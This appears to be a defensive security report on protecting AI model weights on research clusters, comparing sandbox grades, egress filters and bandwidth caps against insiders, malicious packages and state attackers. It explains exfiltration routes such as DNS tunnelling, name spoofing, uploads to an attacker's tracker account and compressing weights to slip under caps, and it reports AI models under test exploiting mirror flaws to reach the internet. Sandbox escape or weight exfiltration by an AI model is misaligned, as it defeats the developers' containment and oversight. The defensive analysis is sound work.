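# Which attackers research-cluster sandboxing and egress controls stop

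## Research clusters, model weights and the five kinds of attacker

A research cluster is a pool of shared machines that an AI developer's staff use to train, fine-tune and study models. It usually stores or can read the developer's most valuable files, the model weights, which are the billions of trained numbers that make up a model. Two kinds of control protect the weights. Sandboxing confines a job to certain files, devices and system functions on its machine, and egress control restricts the data that can leave the network. How much either one helps depends on who the attacker is and how much access they already have.

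### Why a theft is final

Weights are worth stealing because they hold the results of everything spent on developing a model. The American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Thieves avoid these costs but need computing power to run the model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They also need the architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses the weights, which they may be able to infer from the weights themselves.

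A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with the compute, data and engineers to apply it, whereas a stolen weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability".

The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some run on the developer's servers, where staff can watch for misuse and ban accounts, and a thief with a private copy avoids them entirely. Others are part of the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes how a thief can remove these and distribute the unrestricted model at scale. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that once people run a model themselves, its safeguards are "effectively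 meaningless". He was talking about models whose developers publish the weights, but the same applies to a stolen copy.

A company can change a stolen password so that it stops working, but it cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights. The file works wherever it is, the thief can duplicate it at will, and the developer, who still has the original, may not notice the theft. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which treats theft and leakage as separate routes, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. I would be wary of taking much comfort from this, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority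 of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Why research jobs sit close to the weights

A customer who uses a model through a website sends and receives text, so the developer can keep the weights behind a narrow interface. Research is harder to confine to such an interface. Fine-tuning, which means further training on new data, loads the weights into the memory of the cluster's processors, changes them and writes a new version to storage. Researchers who study a model's internals read intermediate values from its calculations. Both kinds of work run code that staff wrote recently on top of third-party software packages, and both tend to leave extra copies of the weights behind.

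RAND lists research as one of five environments in which weights need protection, alongside training, internal use, public access over the internet and installation at a customer's site. The research category covers work on large trained models, not experiments on small ones. RAND also argues that most uses of weights do not require free read access to the whole file, so developers can put copy-resistant interfaces between users and the weights. That seems right for running a model and for much routine fine-tuning, but less obviously so for researchers trying things that no interface yet supports.

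The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how many people should have authorised access to model weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts this number drastically, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

### Three stages of a theft

RAND describes attackers as trying to "reach, gain access to, and exfiltrate" the weights, which gives a theft three stages:

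- **Reach.** The attacker gets code or a person near the weights, for example a program running inside a research job, or a colleague with a login.
- **Read access.** That code or person becomes able to open the weight files, or to read the weights out of memory.
- **Exfiltration.** The data moves out of the defender's network to somewhere the attacker controls. This need not happen over a wire; a disk in a rucksack also counts.

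Sandboxing mainly limits what an attacker who has reached the cluster can read, by blocking running jobs from files they don't need. Egress controls mainly limit exfiltration.

### The five kinds of attacker

| Kind | Access at the start | Skill | Persistence | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software dependency | None of its own; it runs with the rights of the job that loads it | Depends on its author, from amateurs to states | Lasts until someone removes the package | Hostile, often towards anyone who installs it |
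| Careless staff | Ordinary or privileged | Any | None | None |
| Opportunistic insider | An ordinary user's account | That of a normal technical employee | Low; gives up when the easy way fails | Hostile or self-serving |
| Determined insider with privileged access | Administers systems or reads the weights directly | High, with knowledge of the controls | Weeks or months of planning | Deliberate theft |
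| State operator with zero-days | None at first | The highest | Up to years | Theft of a chosen target |

A dependency is outside software that a program needs to run, and a zero-day is a software vulnerability that the vendor and the public do not yet know about. Privileged access means the right to administer systems or read the weights directly, which ordinary users do not have.

These attackers start at different stages. An attacker who publishes a malicious dependency does not have to break in, because an employee completes the reach stage by installing the package. An opportunistic insider already has reach and lacks only a way to read the weights and exfiltrate them. A determined insider with privileged access may already have read access as part of the job, which leaves only exfiltration. State operators usually start outside with no access, but they have the means to complete every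 stage, including by recruiting an insider.

The two insiders differ in persistence as much as in access. One who would copy a file to a personal drive but gives up when first blocked is much easier to stop than one who looks for a way around the block. An employee can change from the first kind to the second after a grievance or an offer of money.

The table includes careless staff, who are not attackers, because they create openings that attackers can use, such as a password left in shared code, a sandbox with the wrong setting, or a forgotten copy of the weights on an unguarded server. The official definition of insider risk quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) groups them with deliberate insiders by covering people who use their authorised access "wittingly or unwittingly" to harm the security of the United States. The difference matters for judging controls, since careless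 people do not try to get around a barrier and will often welcome it.

Such openings also lower the skill a real attacker needs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts about the theft of research ideas, and the experts judged that even amateurs could feasibly exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and a few similar weaknesses. The report attributes this mainly to defenders' human and process failures. Although it covers the theft of ideas rather than weights, a misconfigured server exposes both.

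### RAND's scale of attackers

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) provides the standard vocabulary for ranking attackers who target model weights. It defines five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. The figures for each category are rough upper limits.

| Category | People and time | Budget up to | Starting position |
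|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; or an insider with far fewer resources and significant access |
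| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

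The attacker's budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, and a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. RAND estimates that the top states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations they care about most.

Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to the five categories. An SL3 system, for instance, can "likely thwart" OC3. The claim for SL5 is weaker, in that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" OC5 operations. RAND lists benchmark minimum measures for each level but stresses that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Both scales remain in use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted them unchanged in 2026, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) bases a standard for AI data centres on the top level.

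### How to read the feasibility scores

RAND's team also compiled 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-in. Each vector has a score from 1 to 5 for each of the five attacker categories. A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. For example, finding and exploiting a single zero-day scores 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5 for OC1 to OC5 respectively.

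The score is the chance that one operation succeeds against one arbitrary target, taking into account whether the target has the weakness, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would bother. The target is an average technology company with only SL1 defences (common commercial security). If a vector consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, the score is for a target that has that defence. Success means real progress towards stealing the weights, not necessarily completing the theft.

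The score for a single attack or step can be far from the probability of losing the weights. An attack with a 10% chance of working scores 1, but ten independent attempts have about a 65% chance of at least one success. A step with a 70% chance of working scores 4, but a theft that needs three such steps succeeds only about 34% of the time if they are independent. Neither figure is a forecast, because real attackers retry and switch routes.

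The scores are also opinions. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies, 6 government security specialists and only 2 specialists in insider threats. The experts gave estimates, raised objections to the resulting drafts, and in some cases debated them in workshops. Most commented on a minority of the vectors. The team discarded claims that known cases contradicted, then rounded the remaining answers to what it called a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well on ordinary hacking and on attackers up to OC3, but poorly on supply chain attacks, on bribery and other uses of human agents, and on the strongest states. These areas of poor agreement cover much of what matters for malicious dependencies, recruited insiders and state operators.

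The scores may now be too low. RAND gave two reasons for this in 2024, which were that unknown methods exist and that many attacks never come to light. In a later essay for IFP, the team that developed the scales wrote that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources, which would raise the OC1 and OC2 scores first.

The benchmarks generally introduce measures against an attack vector at the lowest security level whose matching attacker category scores above 1 on that vector. Defences against individual zero-days therefore become relevant at SL2, because OC2 scores 2 on that vector.

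### Where the two scales part ways

RAND's categories rank attackers by resources, but an insider relies on access instead. RAND put disgruntled employees in OC3 with criminal syndicates because it judged that robust defence against either costs about the same. It conceded that the necessary measures only partly overlap, and its SL3 benchmark includes both sets. OC3 therefore covers both opportunistic insiders and determined insiders with privileged access, though stopping each requires very different controls.

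This makes it hard to judge insider risk from the scale. Each score in the OC3 column reflects whichever member of the category is best at the attack, so the 4 for zero-days presumably describes a syndicate, and a resentful researcher would score far lower. The researcher's main advantage is access to the cluster, which the budget figures do not capture. The table also does not show how much a hardened sandbox or a strict egress rule would lower an attacker's chances, because its typical victim has neither.

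The gap is widest at SL2. RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, although RAND notes that they are one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A developer could meet every SL2 measure and still have no specific defence against an employee who copies the weights.

The categories overlap again at OC4 and OC5. Each category includes the capabilities of those below it, so attackers at these levels can do whatever an insider can. RAND's list of attack vectors includes bribery, extortion and placing agents as job candidates, which can give them inside access. An administrator paid by an intelligence service has an employee's access and a state's money and patience, and so belongs in OC4 or OC5 even if their own skills are modest.

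## How sandboxing and egress filtering work, and what each can block

Suppose a researcher wants to fine-tune one of the developer's models on a new set of documents. Her job mounts the weights, attaching the storage folder that holds them so that its programs can open the files. It installs a few software packages from a public registry, a website that hosts free code. While it runs, it sends metrics, such as the model's error after each training step, to a tracker, a web service that graphs them. The same job therefore reads the weights, runs code that strangers wrote and sends data to an outside company.

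### Three grades of sandbox

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls a machine's memory, files, devices and network connections. To open a file or send data, a program makes a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Linux, the usual operating system on research clusters, has more than 300 kinds of system call. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel can take over the host (the machine the job runs on) and every other job there. The grades of sandbox differ mainly in how much of the host's kernel a job can reach.

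The simplest sandbox is a container that shares the host's kernel. A container bundles a program with the software it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), name three Linux features that restrict a container. Namespaces give the job its own list of files, processes and network connections, so that it cannot address anything outside the list. Cgroups limit its use of processors and memory. Seccomp blocks system calls that an ordinary job does not need.

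Inside a container, the fine-tuning job can access the weights folder, its own packages and the graphics processors (GPUs). It can also reach the host's kernel, because every permitted system call goes straight there. The container software passes the GPUs through to the job, so the job can also reach the GPU driver, the part of the kernel that operates them. A flaw in the kernel or the driver can let the job break out of the container, which is called a container escape.

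Code in a container that runs with full administrative privileges, or that mounts the host's system folders, can take over the host without exploiting a flaw. Developers can check for these settings before a job starts. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes policies on the company's research clusters that restrict each job's container privileges and network access.

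A container with a user-space kernel adds a layer between the job and the host. The best-known example is gVisor, an open-source program created by Google. It runs as an ordinary program, intercepts the job's system calls and handles most of them itself, making only a small set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker usually has to break gVisor and then exploit a second flaw in the host's kernel through those few calls. The fine-tuning job gains less from this than most programs, because gVisor forwards many GPU requests to the host's driver, where an attacker may still be able to exploit a flaw. In 2024 OpenAI was using gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", which suggests that ordinary research jobs ran in plain containers.

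A small virtual machine goes further by giving the job its own kernel. Processor features keep that kernel's memory separate from the host's, and the software that runs the virtual machine imitates only a few simple devices. A job that takes over its own kernel still does not control the host. On the host, it can reach only the code behind those imitated devices, the part of the host's kernel that manages virtual machines, and any hardware the host hands over. If the job receives a whole GPU, the driver runs inside the virtual machine, so a driver flaw no longer exposes the host directly. However, the next job to use the GPU may find data left in its memory. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata et al., 2025), a NIST draft that adapts general federal security rules to supercomputers, tells operators to clear that memory before reassigning the GPU.

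Two features of research clusters weaken all three grades. One is the fast network between machines. A large fine-tuning job spreads over many machines, which save time by reading and writing each other's memory directly. Guo and colleagues warn in their 2024 guide that such transfers may bypass the kernel and lose its protections. A sandbox that works by intercepting system calls also misses these transfers, because they make no system calls once the connection is open.

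The other is shared storage. On most supercomputers, each machine that mounts the shared file system enforces the file permissions itself, as Guo and colleagues explain. A job that escapes its container and gains administrator rights on one machine may therefore be able to read everything on the shared storage, including weights it had no permission to open. Depending on configuration, administrator rights on one machine may amount to administrator rights on all of them, according to the guide. Storage that checks each request itself avoids much of this risk. OpenAI's clusters keep research weights in storage accounts on Microsoft's Azure cloud, where access requires authentication and authorisation through Azure, not just a mounted folder.

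### Why a sandbox does not guard the weights inside it

All of these barriers separate the job from the rest of the cluster, but not from the weights the researcher is fine-tuning, because she gave the job access to those weights.

The packages that the job installed run as part of its training program, with the same rights. If one of them contains malicious code that reads the weight files, the kernel allows it because the job is authorised to open those files. The attacker doesn't need to escape the sandbox or break any access rule. Moving the job from a plain container to gVisor or a virtual machine doesn't prevent this, because the weights and the malicious code are still inside the same sandbox.

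Other common protections have the same limitation. Mounting the weights as read-only stops the job from altering the original files but not from copying them. Encrypting the files in storage protects them from someone who steals the disks, but they must be decrypted before a program can train on them. Meta's *Introducing the AI Research SuperCluster* (2022) describes this approach for training data, which stayed encrypted until just before use and was readable only in memory. Meta said this would protect the data even if intruders physically breached the building. The training program still received readable data, and it would receive readable weights under the same scheme.

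A sandbox limits how much a thief can steal through one job. If the container mounts a single model, the thief gets that model but not the others in storage, the credentials on the host or the data of neighbouring jobs. Meta said its previous research cluster ran 35,000 training jobs a day, and at an AI developer most jobs of that kind presumably don't need the most valuable weights. Sandboxing can keep those jobs away from the weights if staff mount only what each job needs.

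Access control determines which jobs get the weights. In OpenAI's 2024 design, access to the storage holding weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set time. This reduces the number of jobs that ever hold the weights, but once a fine-tuning job is approved, everything inside it shares that access.

Developers can also move untrusted code out of the jobs that hold weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that carry out the actions a model chooses during training and testing, such as editing a presentation. The model can run on one set of machines and its code on another, so the sandbox need not contain any weights. A researcher could do the same with data cleaning or graph plotting, but not with training code, which needs the weights in order to change them. The remaining defence for training code is to control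 outgoing traffic.

### Five kinds of egress filter

Computers send data in packets, each marked with its destination's numerical address and a port number that identifies the service there. Before connecting to the tracker, the job looks up the tracker's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names into addresses. The job then usually opens an encrypted connection. A device between the job and the tracker can read the address and usually the name, but not the content. Egress filters differ in which of these they check.

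| Filter | What it compares | What passes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No route | Nothing, because no path out exists | Nothing | Data that leaves through another machine |
| Default-deny by address | Destination address and port | Anything sent to a listed address | The site's name and the content |
| Filtering by name | The host name that the job supplies | Anything sent under a listed name | The page, the account and the content |
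| Inspecting proxy | The whole request, after decryption | Requests that fit the rules | Data disguised as permitted content |
| Internal package mirror | The package name and version | Approved packages or, in looser designs, any public package | What the package does once it runs |

With no network route out of the cluster, the fine-tuning job can reach neither the public registry nor an outside tracker. The researcher has to build the packages into the container beforehand and send her metrics to a tracker inside the cluster. Malicious code in the job cannot send the weights out directly, but it can save a copy to shared storage. Clusters normally have login and file-transfer machines that can read the same storage and connect to the outside, so the weights could still leave through one of them.

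An air gap removes those connected machines too, so staff need another way to bring data in. One option is a data diode, a hardware device that passes data in only one direction. If installed to pass data inwards, it would let packages in and nothing out over the same link.

A default-deny firewall drops every outgoing packet whose destination address and port are not on an allowlist. This blocks the most basic theft, in which malicious code sends files to a server the attacker rents. But an address doesn't reliably identify who is at the other end. Large hosting companies serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same addresses and change those addresses often, so staff who want to allow the package registry may have to allow a whole range, which could also include the attacker's site.

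DNS lookups can also carry data past the firewall. A job must be able to query a DNS server, and many DNS servers forward queries for any name. Malicious code can split a file into pieces and look up many invented names under the attacker's domain, each containing one piece. The attacker's DNS server receives every query, but the firewall registers only packets to a permitted DNS server. A full name can have at most 253 characters, so this method is very slow for a large model but fast enough for a password.

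A filter can allow or block connections by server name, which it reads from the DNS question, the opening message of an encrypted connection or a request to a proxy (a server that makes connections on the job's behalf). Filtering by name works even when several sites share an address, and a DNS server that answers only for listed names also stops malicious code from sending data out through lookups of other names. But the job supplies the name, so if the filter reads it from the opening message without checking that the address belongs to it, malicious code can give the name of an allowed package registry while connecting to a different server. Some hosting companies have also accepted connections with one name outside the encryption and another inside, which attackers used to disguise their traffic as visits to respectable sites. Several large providers have since stopped this.

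An **inspecting proxy** ends the job's encrypted connection, reads the request and opens a new connection to the real destination. The job accepts the proxy as the destination because administrators make the cluster's machines trust the developer's own security certificates. Because the proxy can read requests, its rules can allow downloads from the registry but refuse uploads, or accept metrics only for the developer's own tracker account.

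An inspecting proxy has trouble catching stolen data that is formatted like legitimate traffic. Metrics and weights are both numbers, so malicious code could report a slice of the weights as a long run of error values, and each message would have the correct form. A rule about form will not catch this, but a rule about size or rate, discussed in the next section, might. Once the data reaches the developer's own tracker account, the attacker still has to read it from there. An outsider would need a second break-in to do that, but a colleague of the researcher may already have access to the account.

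Inspection can also introduce security risks and slow traffic. The proxy handles whatever the job sends it and is connected to the internet, so a flaw in the proxy can give the job a way out. Guo and colleagues note that a proxy can let users on a private network download software, but they warn that Squid, a widely used open-source proxy, can itself be a security risk. Their 2025 draft suggests that where inspection slows large data flows, operators can inspect a copy of the traffic instead. That keeps transfers fast, but it detects leaks rather than blocking them, because the data may have left before anyone finds a problem in the copy.

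An **internal package mirror** is a server inside the network that holds copies of public packages. The fine-tuning job installs from the mirror, so the firewall doesn't have to let the job reach the public registry. In a strict mirror, staff or an automated process chooses which packages go in. A looser mirror fetches any requested package it doesn't already have.

Letting jobs install software through an internal mirror is convenient, but it leaves a server with internet access taking requests from every job. OpenAI ran its testing environment in roughly this way. According to its August 2026 technical report, containers were meant to install software through internal mirrors instead of contacting public registries directly, and some could also view web content through a centrally controlled cache. In July 2026, AI models under test exploited flaws in the mirror software to reach the internet.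 Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told the news site The Stack that the sandboxes didn't need such a proxy. He would have people or other software agents outside the sandbox fetch the packages and put them in a read-only location. He was criticising from outside OpenAI, and his design would make researchers wait for packages, but he is right about the mechanism, because a job that can only read a folder has no service to attack.

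Neither kind of mirror stops a malicious package that gets onto the approved list. The mirror serves it like any other approved package, and it then runs in the same environment as the weights.

### When a permitted destination accepts uploads from anyone

Suppose the developer filters by name and allows only the tracker, which seems to be about the narrowest rule that still lets the researcher watch her graphs. The tracker is a commercial service where anyone can open an account, and such services commonly store model files as well as metrics.

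An attacker opens an account with the tracker and writes its access key into a malicious package. When the job runs, the package reads the weights, connects to the tracker under its ordinary name and uploads them to the attacker's account. The filter allows the connection because the tracker's name and address are both on the allowlist. Encryption hides which account receives the data, the only detail that differs from normal use. A rule meant to limit the job to one company therefore lets it send data to anyone who signs up with that company.

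The same problem affects cloud storage, code-hosting sites and any other website where strangers can post, so the length of an allowlist is a misleading measure of its strength. Thirty sites that only serve downloads may be safer than one that accepts files from anyone, although even a download request can carry a little data in its URL.

The developer can close the gap in a few ways. It can run its own tracker inside the cluster and remove the outside one from the allowlist. It can use an inspecting proxy that adds the developer's access key to each request and discards any other. Or it can use private links, which connect a network to a cloud service without crossing the public internet. On Azure, a private link leads to a single resource, such as one storage account, so an attacker can't use it to reach their own account on the same service. OpenAI said in 2024 that it used private links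 extensively, and that they removed routes to the internet and kept the allowlist short.

### Published designs, and how far they still apply

The strictest network rule in a published design is that of Meta's Research SuperCluster. As of January 2022, the cluster had no direct connections to or from the internet, and traffic could flow only from Meta's production data centres. It may still have had an indirect path to the internet, because data centres that serve the public have internet connections of their own. Meta said the rule was meant to protect the user data it trained on, and did not discuss the theft of weights in the announcement. Meta (2023) announced in May 2023 that the cluster had grown from 6,080 GPUs to 16,000. The 2022 account is still a good example of the no-route approach, but it predates that expansion and is weak evidence of how Meta protects weights in 2026.

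NIST's two documents are current guidance, but they recommend practices and do not record what AI developers do. The 2024 guide, SP 800-223, divides a supercomputer into four zones, for access, management, computing and data storage. Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. The fine-tuning job would run in the computing zone and read its weights from the storage zone, and any outside connection the researcher made would go through the access zone. This puts all the filtering in one place, but it also concentrates risk there, because the access zone holds the login and file-transfer machines that can carry data out. According to the guide, sites often leave conventional firewalls off the path to their transfer machines because firewalls slow transfers.

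The companion document, SP 800-234, covers 288 security controls and adds advice specific to supercomputers for 60 of them. In the May 2025 draft, none of that advice concerns boundary protection, the group of controls that includes default-deny for network traffic. Operators therefore get only the general federal rule, with no help applying it to a cluster where researchers install new packages every day. The draft acknowledges that a list of approved programs may be impractical where users write or bring in their own software. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, also adapts 60 controls.

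OpenAI's 2024 account comes closest to describing a cluster that holds valuable weights. Its research network blocked outbound traffic except to listed destinations, and staff could make exceptions if they added compensating safeguards. OpenAI deliberately withheld details of how it detects intrusions.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), summarising a Financial Times article based on unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had a "deny-by-default" approach to internet access within its internal systems and had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure. OpenAI had already described default-deny for its research clusters in 2024, so what was new may have been that it extended the policy to other systems. The air-gapping goes beyond the 2024 account, but the report does not identify which systems it covers. A fine-tuning job that depends on an outside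 tracker could not run on an air-gapped system unchanged.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) supersedes parts of both earlier designs. It sets out requirements the company adopted after the July incident. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any job that runs untrusted code, including code a model wrote, whereas in 2024 it used gVisor only for some higher-risk tasks. The requirement also covers software that an attacker could compromise through the model outputs it processes. OpenAI does not specify whether a public package counts as untrusted code, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning job would need the stronger sandbox.

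OpenAI now designs its controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service does not by itself open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. This requirement addresses the weakness of the on-demand mirror. A mirror could meet it if, for instance, a separate firewall allowed it to contact only the public registry. The company has also removed some shared services and reduced standing privileges, the administrative rights that accounts hold permanently.

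OpenAI was still rolling out these requirements in mid-August. It applied the strictest level to cyber-related work and to jobs involving Astra, its most capable upcoming model at the time, and a significant number of Astra jobs were on hold until staff could move them to the new environment.

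## How bandwidth limits slow the theft of weights

A bandwidth limit caps how much data can leave the network per unit of time, whatever its destination or format. It therefore slows even a thief who gets past the filters described so far by sending data to a permitted site in a permitted format. Malicious code in the researcher's fine-tuning job might still find a way to upload weights through the tracker, but it could send only a small part of the file each day.

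### Why size helps the defender

The size of a model's weights is the number of parameters (the individual trained numbers) times the storage each one takes. A trillion parameters fill 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), at one byte each, and 2 TB at two bytes each, a common choice. RAND noted in 2024 that frontier models already reached terabytes. It expected them to grow substantially and thought this growth would make theft easier to monitor or prevent.

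Researchers mostly need to send out far less than 1 TB. Ten pages of English text take up about 30 kilobytes, so 1 TB would hold about 33 million ten-page reports. Error values, graphs and code are small too. The cap covers only outgoing data, so researchers can still download training data sets of many terabytes.

Staff copy new versions of a model to other data centres and make backups. Some of these transfers are as large as a theft, so a cap loose enough to allow them would let an attacker take the weights almost as quickly as if there were no cap. The developer can avoid this by treating its sites as a single protected zone and applying the cap at the zone's edge. The cap also has to cover the zone's total outbound traffic, because if each of 1,000 machines may send 1 GB a day, malicious code running on all of them can send 1 TB a day.

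### The arithmetic of a slow theft

The number of days a theft takes is

T = S / (c × R)

where S is the size of the weights, R is the outflow the thief can use per day, and c is the factor by which the thief can shrink the copy before sending it. If the defender has the same chance p of detecting the theft on every day that it lasts, the thief's chance of finishing undetected is

(1 − p)^T

In one example, the weights are 1 TB, the thief can use all of a 1 GB daily cap, and the chance of detection is 1% a day.

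| Shrinkage factor c | Days to finish | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shrinkage) | 1,000 | about 0.004% |
| 16 | 62.5 | about 53% |
| 100 | 10 | about 90% |

A cap that almost certainly stops a thief who has to send a full-size copy of the weights gives a thief who can shrink the copy 16-fold an even chance of success. To hold the thief's chance to 1%, the cap must make the theft last about 458 days. That means a cap of 2.2 GB a day if the thief cannot shrink the copy, 136 MB a day if the thief can shrink it 16-fold, and 22 MB a day if 100-fold.

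Better detection also helps, though less against a fast theft. If p rises from 1% to 5%, a thief who can shrink the copy 16-fold succeeds about 4% of the time, but one who can shrink it 100-fold still succeeds 60% of the time. The security team must also block the theft before the copy is complete. A team that takes two weeks to investigate an alert will lose the weights in a ten-day theft, even if the alert comes on the first day.

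The formula treats p, the daily chance of detection, as constant, but a thief who sends less data per day is presumably harder to notice. If p falls in proportion to the daily volume, slowing down gains the thief almost nothing, because halving the daily risk while doubling the number of days leaves the total risk nearly the same. Slowing down helps only if p falls faster than the volume, for example because an alarm triggers only above a daily threshold. Defenders can reduce this advantage by also monitoring the total volume sent over weeks and months.

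*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fast theft, which finishes before people can respond, from theft over days or weeks, which gives staff time to step in. If the theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be valuable by the end, even if nobody notices. A thief who needed 1,000 days would end up with a model almost three years old, although an old model can still be dangerous if its developers withheld it because of what it could do.

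### Anthropic's limits, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic introduced bandwidth limits when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as part of a package of more than 100 new security controls. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's own grade of protection and is separate from RAND's SL3. Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and considered them more experimental than its other measures, many of which it had copied from security-conscious organisations. It did not publish the size of the cap.

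Anthropic aims to lower the limits until even a thief who has compromised much of the rest of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. In the formula, the company wants to both cut R and raise p.

According to Anthropic, setting bandwidth limits had already improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks, because it forced the company to find out how data was leaving its internal systems. This benefit is plausible even if the cap doesn't slow a thief. Staff need to know what normal traffic looks like to choose a sensible limit, and once they know that, a large unexplained transfer stands out.

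Anthropic also wrote in 2025 that it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that bandwidth limits were a step in that direction. In a May 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, it said that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By 19 October 2026 it had built prototype isolated environments, mainly to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and planned to deploy systems soon for running models in isolated environments. It did not announce a date for moving research into such environments.

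The limits remain in place. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed them first among ten notable controls and said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. That is a weaker claim than the 2025 aim of making theft before detection very difficult. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is about the company's next report, lists the same ten controls. It says Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the bandwidth limits have one.

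The Risk Reports also exclude state attackers with novel chains of zero-days, and insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections for most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders.

### How far a thief can shrink the copy

Developers already compress models two- to fourfold to make them cheaper to run, but those compressed models have to work immediately. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training after the theft. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) tests how much smaller this makes the file.

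Researchers reported shrinking Qwen2-1.5B, an openly published model with 1.5 billion parameters, to one-sixteenth of its size. They repaired the shrunken copy by training it on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01% of what the model's developer had used. The repaired copy scored 54.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 for the original.

The result is a little weaker than it looks. The copy's error in predicting ordinary web text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so the repair restored the test score more fully than it restored the underlying model. The copy took up 1.15 bits per parameter, about 14 times smaller than the usual 16 bits. With c at 14 instead of 16, the theft in the table takes about 72 days and succeeds 49% of the time, so the correction makes little practical difference.

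Results on Qwen2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, were clearly worse. The original scored 70.5 on the same test, while a copy shrunk about fivefold scored 65.5 and one shrunk more than tenfold scored 48.5. Brown and colleagues gave this model only 50 million tokens of repair, a twentieth of what the smaller model received, so the worse results could come from the model's size, the smaller amount of repair, or both.

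There is little evidence for much larger compression factors. The researchers compressed Meta's Llama-3-70B 160-fold and found that the restored weights were still close to the originals, but they lacked the resources to fully evaluate whether the model still worked. They suggest that larger models may be easier to compress. If so, the 100-fold row of the table could be realistic for a frontier model, but the paper does not show this. A developer choosing a cap should probably still allow for more than 16-fold compression, because the thief chooses the method and can use any improvement published before the theft.

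Brown and colleagues also modelled a theft from a public service, in which the thief has compromised the server and hides data in its replies to accounts the thief controls. They assumed a 3.6 TB model, up to 200,000 such accounts and a tenth of each reply available for hidden data. If each account receives ten pages of text a day, the thief can extract about 600 MB a day. Stealing the full model would then take roughly 6,000 days, and stealing a copy compressed 32-fold would take 188 days. If each account also receives one image a day, the thief can extract about 31 GB a day, which cuts the times to 118 days for the full model and less than 4 days for the compressed copy.

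These figures are rough upper estimates of what a thief could use, but they show how strongly the service's legitimate traffic determines R. A research cluster does not have to answer millions of customers, so if the developer keeps public services off it, the developer can set a much lower cap there than on the servers that run its products.

Making the weights harder to compress achieves much less. Brown and colleagues tried to do this with further training, which raised the cost of compression by 3–10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights that can identify a stolen copy and record where it came from. It survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark doesn't slow the theft, but it may help the developer find out which server the weights leaked from.

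### Checking a model's replies

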